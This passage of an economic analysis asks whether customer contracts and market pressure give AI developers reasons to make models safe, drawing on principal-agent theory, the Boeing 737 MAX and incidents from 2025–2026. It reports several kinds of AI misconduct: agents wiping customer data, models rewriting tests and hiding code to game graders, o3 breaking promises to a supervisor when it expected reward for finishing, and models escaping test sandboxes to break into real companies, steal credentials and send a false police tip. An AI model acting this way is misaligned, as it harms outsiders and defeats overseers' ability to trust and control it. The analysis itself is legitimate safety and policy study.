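Dispositions that harm outsiders are even harder to cover, because they may show only in situations that haven't arisen or when the model works for somebody else. The baker's threat to buy elsewhere could enforce quality where the contract couldn't, because the baker and the miller could both see when flour was bad. But the bank can't observe how its model would treat a stranger, and a court can't verify it, so a relational contract has no advantage over a formal one here.

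An outsider can check whether the developer ran an agreed set of tests and what the results were, so the parties can contract on these as a proxy for the model's disposition. The developer then has a reason to train the model to pass those tests, which may not make it safer in other situations.

### How written terms affect unwritten promises

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied contracts based on such imperfect measures in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, a worker and a firm can both see what the worker contributes, but a court can verify only a cruder measure, such as the number of units produced, which the worker can sometimes raise without helping the firm much. The firm can pay a contractual bonus on the crude measure and promise a second, unenforceable bonus on the true contribution.

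The firm is tempted to keep the promised bonus, b, for itself. If it does, the worker never trusts it again, and the firm has to rely on the contractual bonus alone, or close if that would lose money. The promise is credible only if

b ≤ (V − F)/r

Here V is the firm's profit per period while it keeps its word, F is its profit per period after it breaks its word (zero if it closes), and r is the interest rate per period. Dividing by r is equivalent to multiplying by δ/(1 − δ) in the earlier condition. If V is $1,000, r is 5 per cent and F is zero, the firm can credibly promise a bonus of up to $20,000. If the firm could still earn $600 a period after breaking its word, by using the contractual bonus alone, the limit falls to $8,000.

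Improving the written terms can therefore help or hurt. In some cases neither a written bonus nor a promised one is profitable alone, but a combination is. But if the firm could do well enough using the crude measure alone, no promised bonus is credible, even one that would have produced the best possible result.

In the bank's case the developer makes the unwritten promise, but the same reasoning applies. Without written data protection, the bank couldn't send its clients' loan files to the developer, and the account might be worth only $0.5 million a quarter in rent. With the protection it is worth $2 million. The data clause has nothing to do with testing, but if δ is 0.95 and the bank is certain to notice a lapse and leave, the clause raises the largest temptation the developer will resist from $9.5 million to $38 million.

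The same clause might also make the bank more willing to stay after the developer breaks its promise to test. If the bank removed only its most sensitive work and left the developer with $1.5 million a quarter, the developer would lose $0.5 million a quarter, and the limit would be back at $9.5 million.

Service credits are too small to deter much by themselves. The bank spends $1 million a month, so it could claim at most $500,000 from Google for a month's outages, while the account's future business is worth $38 million. The credit matters more for its effect on the bank's next decision. If the bank's managers think the credit settles the matter, the developer can miss its target whenever that is cheaper. For example, it would save $50,000 by paying a $100,000 credit instead of spending $150,000 on extra machines. If the managers take the credit and still hold the outage against the developer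 at renewal, the SLA strengthens their threat, because both sides agreed beforehand on what counted as a failure.

With a low cap on liability, the bank can recover little through arbitration, so leaving is its main sanction. The developer then has more reason to expect the bank to leave than if it could stay and collect full compensation. But a bank that bears most of its own losses may be unwilling to give the developer important work, which lowers π. The cap also depends on spending. Two months into the relationship, a bank that had paid $1 million a month could recover no more than $2 million. If it later moved half its work to a rival developer in protest, the cap on any new claim would shrink by half over the following year.

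### Public buyers

Governments buy on behalf of the public, so they have more reason than a bank to care about harm to outsiders. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. It told agencies in M-25-22 to stop developers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to obtain terms that make it practical to change supplier. It required agencies in M-25-21 to test and monitor "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Someone applying for benefits could gain from this without being a party to the contract. But the duty to test falls mainly on the agency and covers only its own use of the model.

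The Office of Management and Budget came closer to contracting on a model's dispositions in memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025 to carry out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies that buy large language models have to include terms requiring "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, a developer that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem may have to pay to remove the model. The government thus gets a written promise about how a model tends to behave, with a remedy attached, which private buyers don't get in the standard terms. But agencies check compliance largely through the developer's own documents, such as model cards, and through user reports. The two principles also don't cover an agent that exceeds its permissions or a model that helps someone build a weapon.

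The European Commission's network of public buyers published model contractual clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the supplier has to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. These duties go beyond what Anthropic or OpenAI promises in its standard terms, and they protect people outside the contract. But the clauses are voluntary for public bodies, and they leave liability to the main contract. If that contract had the usual liability cap, a supplier that ignored a serious risk might owe no more than a year's fees.

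Some public buyers get little beyond extra data protection. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* adds duties about student records but keeps the "as is" disclaimer and caps liability at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Public buyers also don't always use their bargaining power to ask for more caution. The Pentagon, for example, wanted Anthropic to drop contractual limits on how the military could use Claude.

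## Whether pressure for reliability also improves safety

The bank can count misread loan files and switch developers if there are too many, but it can't see how its model would treat a stranger. Pressure from the bank could still affect strangers, because the developer uses the same staff, computers and training methods for reliability and safety. Complaints about loan files might lead the developer to train a model that is more careful about everything, or might equally lead it to move engineers from safety research to loan files.

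### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when someone has several duties and is rewarded for only some of them. It opens with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

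In the bank's case, the developer is in the teacher's position. Let e1 be the effort it puts into reliability, which the bank measures, and e2 the effort it puts into safety, meaning here the dispositions that the bank can't measure. Both are counted relative to what the developer would do without pressure from customers, so a negative e2 means it does less safety work than that. It might do some safety work without such pressure because its staff care about the risks, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers teach some higher-order skills without extra pay.

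Suppose each unit of reliability effort brings the developer b in future business, while safety effort brings it nothing. The cost of departing from its unprompted choices is

½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each further step away from those choices cost more than the last. The final term describes how work on one quality affects the cost of the other. If k is positive, the two are substitutes: reliability work makes safety work more expensive, perhaps because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, they are complements, and reliability work makes safety work cheaper. For example, a tool that engineers build to trace errors in loan files might also help them find dangerous tendencies. The developer has a best choice only if k lies between −1 and 1.

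The developer adds reliability effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. It also adjusts safety effort until no further change would save money. These two conditions are

b = e1 + k·e2

0 = e2 + k·e1

The second gives e2 = −k·e1. Putting that into the first gives

e1 = b/(1 − k²) and e2 = −k·b/(1 − k²)

If b is 1, reliability effort rises by 1.33 whether k is 0.5 or −0.5. Safety effort falls by 0.67 when k is 0.5 and rises by 0.67 when k is −0.5. The bank sees the same improvement in its loan files either way, so it can't tell from them whether its pressure has made the model safer or more dangerous.

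The sign of k depends on whether the developer's work on reliability makes its work on safety easier or harder, not on what customers want. A bank might value a model that is both reliable and safe far more than one that is only reliable, but this doesn't make it easier for the developer to produce both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best not to reward the part of a job that is easy to measure. Home renovation contracts, for example, seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder chasing a bonus might neglect details that the homeowner would struggle to check. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. The result assumes that every hour on one task leaves an hour less for the other and that the job is worthless if the builder neglects the unmeasured part.

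Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can partly do this by setting up a safety team with its own budget and no sales targets. But the work is harder to separate than the people, because the same training run produces both the model's skill with loan files and its dispositions.

### Failures that hurt the customer

A negative k is most plausible for agents, because an agent that oversteps usually harms the company using it before anybody else. In April 2026 an agent destroyed three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while people online blamed Crane (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the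 agent then apologised. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

Even a customer who doesn't care about strangers can be angry when an agent deletes files by mistake or exceeds its permissions. To keep such customers, a developer has to train its models to check before deleting anything, stay within their permissions and ask when they are unsure. These habits would also protect a stranger whose computers the agent happened to reach.

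But some accidents have little to do with an agent's dispositions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a technical fault. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that deletes what seems to be a temporary copy can destroy the originals. Fixing this fault would make an agent more competent, but would do little to stop one that recognises a folder as off limits and opens it anyway.

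*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such losses, so it has an incentive to find many, and the count doesn't show how often these accidents happen. Still, the cases suggest that many customers have selfish reasons to want better-behaved agents.

Customers also have reason to complain when an agent fakes its work. Suppose the bank asks an agent to repair a payments program until it passes a set of tests. The agent could instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both learned to alter the test files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes these models and also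 mentions METR's pre-release evaluation of a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During that evaluation, the model hid code in its draft answers to extract information about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

This kind of cheating may also lead to wider misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations. A developer that stops its models from cheating because coding customers are tired of paying for fake repairs might therefore also make them behave better in general. Reliability would then strongly complement safety, but this depends on how the developer removes the cheating. It could train the model to aim for working programs, or unintentionally train it to cheat only where nobody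 will notice.

### Training a model to please its grader

Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer whose customers want better code will probably do more of this training on coding tasks. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart, because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

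Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another that works equally well. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The model is following the grader if each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, and following users if each copy writes in the style they prefer.

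The researchers didn't just state the preferences in the model's instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. They described a grader and users who disagree because a model that had read only about the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them, and follow the grader to help users.

They tested the method on three versions of an open model, having trained one to favour the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the versions trained to favour the grader and the leadership. The version trained to favour users came out slightly on the grader's side in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

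They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of these other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but less certain on longer, more realistic ones.

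Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
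|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a customer that could check for honesty only under those conditions would prefer it. But its honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted than the earlier version's did. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

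This is evidence that k can be positive. When the developer trains the model harder on scored tasks, the model becomes less trustworthy where it predicts that the score rewards something else. Redwood's two trained models also followed the grader more than the originals did. Learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

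The study doesn't measure k, because it involved no customers and didn't vary how much a developer stood to gain from reliability. It covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so a model that customers can buy might behave better. However, the researchers argue that safety training may not remove the problem. A model that already follows its grader could respond to safety training by learning what the safety grader rewards. Its test results would then improve, but it would behave the same when it thinks nobody is grading.

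Competition for resources also points to a positive k. Engineers and computing time are limited, so a developer that uses them to fix the errors its largest customers complain about has less of both for risks that no customer has mentioned. Amodei's remark that safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear suggests that safety and commercial demands sometimes compete at Anthropic.

One value of k probably can't describe all safety work. Suppose the developer can work on two kinds of safety. The first is training agents not to overstep, which becomes easier as reliability improves (k = −0.5). The second is making sure models behave well when they think nobody is grading them, which becomes harder (k = 0.5). If the two kinds of safety work don't affect each other and b is again 1, reliability effort rises by 2, effort against overstepping rises by 1, and effort on ungraded behaviour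 falls by 1. The bank would notice fewer errors and fewer deleted files, and could reasonably conclude that the developer had become more careful, because it couldn't see that effort on ungraded behaviour had fallen.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Even a bank that could see all of a model's dispositions would have little reason to punish the developer for most of the dangerous ones. The relationship rent, π, doesn't include losses to strangers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital but the bank's loan files are as accurate as before, the account is still worth $2 million a quarter to the developer.

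Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 10,000, and the disaster would cost the world $100 billion. The precaution is then worth $10 million a year to the world. If the bank would bear a hundred-thousandth of the damage, or $1 million, the precaution is worth only $100 a year to it. Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year. If they all valued the precaution as the bank does, and somehow agreed to pay for it together, they would offer $1.19 million a year, less than an eighth of its value to the world.

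Some harm to strangers also hurts the bank, through a lawsuit or damage to its reputation, and the developer then has a reason to prevent that harm to avoid losing the bank's business.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about what buyers can do. They argue that companies already treat AI risk as a business risk, and that uncertainty about it holds back adoption. A developer that can show its model is safe should therefore win customers. They value an AI investment by taking its expected return and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

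RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the buyer's expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose one model offers the bank an expected return of $10 million with a σ of $4 million, and another offers $9.5 million with a σ of $2 million. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth $8 million to the bank and the second $8.5 million. The bank will give up $500,000 of expected return for the more predictable model, so its developer has a commercial reward for one kind of safety.

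But this formula includes only the bank's own returns. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. If the second model were also more likely to help a stranger build a weapon, its value to the bank would still be $8.5 million.

In the multitask model, a buyer that leaves out this harm sets the wrong reward for reliability. If the buyer can measure reliability exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that the best reward for it is the value of reliability minus k times the value of safety. Suppose one unit of reliability effort is worth 1 to the bank and one unit of safety effort is worth 1 to outsiders. If we count everyone's interests, the best reward is 0.5 when k is 0.5 and pressure for reliability crowds out safety, and 1.5 when k is −0.5 and the pressure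 improves safety. The bank ignores the outsiders and offers 1 in both cases, which is too much in the first and too little in the second.

Two commenters on an online forum argued about whether corporate customers would reward a developer for reducing catastrophic risk. The sceptic said that customers would pay only to avoid ordinary failures, because a catastrophe would affect them whichever developer they bought from. The other replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. A company would want to stop a model from secretly running its own tasks on computers the company was paying for, and that behaviour might also be a sign of a far more dangerous tendency. Business leaders would also want to avoid the economic turmoil that a badly misaligned model could cause.

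The sceptic accepted the example of the stolen computing time but not the wider argument. The sceptic compared a customer's choice of supplier to its greenhouse gas emissions, because both mostly affect other people. A developer that advertised "10% less existential risk" would be like a company that promised a tenth of its revenue to climate charities. Some customers would like the promise, but few would pay much for it.

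The sceptic also pointed out that when a developer finds a way to make models less dangerous, publishing it lets every rival use it, which reduces total risk much more than keeping it secret. A customer that cared about everyone should therefore reward publication as well as the research. But customers can benefit from published research through any developer that adopts it, so they have no need to stay with the one that did the work. A developer that sells itself on safety even has a reason to keep useful methods secret. Customer pressure could then make one developer's model safer while leaving the others more dangerous than they needed to be.

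### Models that no customer tests

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. No customer runs a pilot on such a model or reads its logs, and no customer account depends on it, so q and π are both zero.

Customers didn't see the versions of o3 in the reward-seeking study, which were intermediate stages of training. OpenAI and Apollo learned about the models' broken promises only because they went looking. Anthropic has found related behaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. Højmark and colleagues add that automated AI research, where failures could be especially damaging, is very different from the short tasks they tested.

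Suppose a developer's agent tends to get around restrictions. If it deletes an audit log at a bank that uses it, the bank complains. But if it switches off a monitoring program on the developer's own computers to finish an experiment sooner, only people who work for the developer can object, and some of them may be pleased that the experiment finished early.

The developer does have its own reasons to take care. It would lose months of work if an agent corrupted its research, and if it plans to sell the model later, the behavior it trains for customers will also be present when its own staff use the model. These reasons are weaker for a model it never intends to sell, and they don't cover harm to outsiders. Customers may even add to the danger, because they move their work to whichever developer has the best model. This gives each developer a reason to speed up its research by giving internal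 agents more freedom and less supervision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines are among the most expert customers. They employ pilots and engineers who know the product, and they buy from the same manufacturers for decades. Macaulay expected them to bargain for precise, enforceable terms, and Southwest Airlines did so when it ordered Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft still had a hidden hazard. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

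The hazard was in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots couldn't recover. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces part of the cause to something Boeing's customers wanted.

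Airlines wanted their pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without flight simulator training. Simulators were expensive and scarce. Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and, as late as January 2020, only three MAX simulators. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. Boeing would also cover training costs beyond ten hours if regulators required longer training or a simulator.

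The committee's staff estimated Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. Southwest had 34 of the aircraft, 246 more on firm order and options to buy another 115, or 395 in total. The estimate seems to include the options, which Southwest had not committed to use. Without them, Boeing's exposure would have been $280 million, which is still a strong incentive.

Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX, Michael Teal, told investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". This gave Boeing a reason not to draw attention to anything new. After a meeting about MCAS in 2013, an employee wrote that if Boeing emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing also left out a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led regulators to require simulator training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more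 than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about this, and the FAA approved about two hours of computer-based training.

In the multitask model, low training costs were the measured quality and the pilots' ability to cope with a faulty sensor was the unmeasured one. These two qualities conflicted more directly than if they had only competed for engineers' time, because each warning about MCAS made it harder to claim that the aircraft needed little training. When one airline considered requiring simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked it out of the idea. He later boasted that the company had saved "a sick amount of $$$$" through such efforts.

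Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme at Boeing, gave a different account. They said they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract, and argued that making the two models similar was safer, since a pilot might fly both on the same day and shouldn't have to remember which was which. If they were right, k would be negative, and the airlines' demand would have improved safety. Their argument has some merit, because unnecessary differences do confuse pilots. But MCAS was a difference that the pilots didn't know about, and a similar cockpit couldn't prepare them for it.

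The evidence doesn't show that the Southwest clause caused the crashes. Boeing was promising minimal training to many airlines, and the committee's Democratic majority staff also blamed mistaken engineering assumptions and weak FAA oversight. One disaster also doesn't show that pressure from airlines usually fails to improve safety. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, and airlines' demands may have contributed to that.

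In one respect, the case is more worrying for AI than the problem of harm to strangers. The airlines had a far stronger incentive to avoid the hazard than a bank has to prevent an attack on somebody else's network, since the passengers were their own customers and regulators grounded their aircraft after the second crash. That incentive didn't help because the airlines didn't know about the hazard.

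A bank could ask for a term like Southwest's. Risk reviews are slow and expensive, so it might reasonably demand a refund whenever a model update forces it to repeat one. The developer would then have a reason to keep its updates small, but also to describe large changes as small ones.

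## How customers responded to safety incidents

Customers' threat to leave works only if they sometimes carry it out or the developer expects them to. Several incidents between July 2025 and November 2026 show how customers responded when models harmed outsiders and when their own data was at risk.

### The claim that safety sells

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she told WIRED in December 2025, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its favour.

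Nobody asks for a less safe product, but a customer may still choose one because it is cheaper or more capable. Confirming Amodei's claim would therefore require evidence that customers gave something up for safety. The clearest case would be a company that left a developer over harm to third parties and accepted a weaker or more expensive model from another. Customers demanding new contract terms after an incident would also support the claim, as would a drop in spending at the developer responsible but not at its rivals.

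Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety incidents could hurt its reputation and business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk, but rarely for listing an unlikely one. The warning is therefore evidence that Anthropic thinks customers could react badly, but it doesn't show that any have.

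A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, argues that Anthropic has done less for safety than would serve its own business over the next three to 12 months. If so, Anthropic has been slow to respond to a real commercial reward for safety. The self-enforcement condition would then overstate how much care customers get, because it assumes that a developer knows its own interests.

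### Five incidents

| Incident | How customers learned of it | Quality concerned | Customer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The posts were public | A disposition that harms others | A federal purchasing agency dropped Grok, then offered it to other agencies |
| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it | A disposition that harms others | Calls for safer testing; no cancellation found |
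| Claude's break-ins, disclosed July to September 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them | A disposition that harms others | Calls for safer testing; no cancellation found |
| Claude's actions on real websites, October 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them | A disposition that harms others | None found |
| Leak of Claude Enterprise account data in South Korea, November 2026 | A formal leak report | Data handling | Customers checked their own exposure; no cancellation found |

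Grok's posts were the easiest of these incidents to detect because anyone could read them. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot, which xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and apologised. On 14 July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Another federal buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA), did react. The GSA negotiates purchases for government agencies, and WIRED reported in August 2025 that it had dropped xAI from a planned deal after the posts. WIRED later reported that the White House had told the GSA to make Grok available. That September the GSA offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, and a year later Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to Grok and ChatGPT. The GSA was willing to drop xAI over a disposition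 that harmed outsiders, but its political superiors overruled it, so xAI kept the government's business even though the probability of detection was as high as it could be.

The incidents of 2026 happened mostly in tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI later said its models had compromised four services, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the models were trying to get a high score rather than following a longer-term plan.

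Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models were supposed to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole its credentials and used them to get further into its network. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as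 real. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

No customer is publicly known to have cancelled, paused or renegotiated a contract over either developer's break-ins. This is fairly weak evidence that none did, because companies seldom announce such decisions and can cut their usage without telling anybody. Customers also had a reason to stay, since the victims were other companies and Anthropic said that the safeguards on the models it sells would have blocked the behaviour.

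Most of the known reactions were advice about safer testing and use. Accenture's head of cybersecurity told Alspach that agents need a "true air gap", meaning a test network with no connection to the outside world. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the risk "no longer hypothetical" in an alert to companies that use agents, *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Morningstar's analyst said that agents' failures could cost investors money in several ways, including by damaging enterprise trust. Anthropic has warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, but Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that warning in connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

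In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". But they complained as victims of the model's conduct, not as customers, and had no payments to withhold.

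Customers behaved differently when the leaked data was their own. *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* (최, 2026) describes the aftermath of a leak of account data from Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's version of Claude for large organisations. Customers investigated whether they were among the about 100 South Korean companies affected and waited for the privacy regulator's findings. CJ OnStyle, a shopping company that had adopted Claude for all its staff in June, confirmed that it was not affected. Samsung SDS, which supplies Claude to 70,000 employees at Samsung companies, said it could not confirm either way. An employee of another customer, an IT services firm, wanted to check the firm's defences against suspicious emails.

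최 reports no cancellations either, though the article appeared while the investigation was still under way. One person in the industry found the leak particularly awkward because Anthropic had won Korean customers by marketing itself as secure and reliable. The customers first tried to find out how much damage they had suffered, as the self-interested bank in the earlier examples would. No customer is known to have made a similar effort after the break-ins to find out whether the model it used would attack a third party.

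### What the third-quarter figures can show

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, the quarter in which it disclosed the break-ins. The company first told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), then revised the growth to 47 per cent in its amended prospectus. Customers plainly didn't leave in large numbers, but growth had been 144 per cent in the previous quarter, so the company might still have lost some business because of the incidents.

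The timing makes this more plausible. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, starts from a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion for the month. Subtracting that from the final quarterly total leaves $11.6 billion for August and September together. If growth was steady after July, it was about 4.5 per cent a month, compared with about 35 per cent a month in the second quarter. Sales growth therefore seems to have slowed sharply just after the disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July.

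However, the July figure of $5.4 billion may be too high. Companies often annualise revenue from their most recent weeks, and if Anthropic used the end of July, it earned less than that over the whole month and grew faster afterwards than estimated here. Blodget also suggests explanations unrelated to safety, including a quiet August, a shortage of computing capacity, and customers moving some work to cheaper Chinese models. Other commentators point to the quality of Anthropic's models and its data-retention rule.

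Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the $600 million of price cuts also held growth down. With the same usage at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent. But the lower prices probably encouraged some customers to use more, so the effect of the cuts on revenue is uncertain.

These larger effects could easily hide an effect from the break-ins. Suppose customers reacted by spending 2 per cent less on Claude in August and September than they otherwise would have. Anthropic would have lost about $240 million, and its quarterly growth would have been 47 per cent instead of 49. The company's own revenue figure changed by nearly as much between October and November. A loss that size would have been a serious penalty for a lapse in testing, but nobody could detect it in the quarterly total.

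The comparison with OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect either. OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in nine days before Anthropic, and its models had exploited a new flaw to get out, while Claude had used access that was already open. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI that quarter. A customer that moved from Claude to OpenAI's models in August probably didn't do so to punish break-ins.

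Monthly spending records from individual companies would allow a better test of how the incidents affected spending. Axios cites data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. Suppose such records showed that companies whose agents could reach the open internet cut their AI spending by 6 per cent after July, while those that used the same models only to draft documents cut theirs by 1 per cent. The 5-point difference would be a better estimate of the incidents' effect than the total fall, since a quiet August should affect both groups. The difference still wouldn't be conclusive, because a rival's new coding model might attract the companies with agents more than the others.

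### Learning of an incident from the developer

Customers learned of the test break-ins from the developers. The main exception was a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. Of the organisations that Claude had broken into, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed before it warned them.

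Anthropic hadn't noticed its own incidents either. The earliest happened in April, but the company began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It identified all three the next day, in a review of 141,006 test runs. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* comments that the break-ins might never have come to light if OpenAI had not spoken first. Before then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of the records afterwards.

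A customer that punishes disclosed incidents gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Suppose disclosing a break-in would cost the developer $50 million in lost business, while getting caught hiding one would cost it $200 million. If the chance of getting caught is r, silence costs $200 million × r on average, so the developer is better off keeping quiet whenever r is below 25 per cent. If r were only 5 per cent, customers would have to punish a cover-up more than 20 times as severely as a disclosure to make disclosure the better choice. They could do this by punishing cover-ups more or disclosures less, but punishing disclosures less also weakens the incentive to prevent break-ins.

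The developer can also protect itself by not looking for incidents. If it never reviews its test records, it can truthfully tell customers that it knows of none. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One searches thoroughly and reports nine, and the other hardly searches and reports one. A bank that compared the reports would move its work to the second developer, although the first is more likely to fix the causes.

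Several things made it easier for Anthropic to be honest in July 2026. Once OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, people were bound to ask its rivals whether they had had one too, which made silence riskier. Anthropic was also less likely to lose angry customers to OpenAI, their most obvious alternative, because OpenAI had just admitted to something similar. The disclosure also showed that Anthropic's model was capable enough to break into companies. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the question of whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". If some buyers took it as an advertisement, the announcement might have won business as well as lost it.

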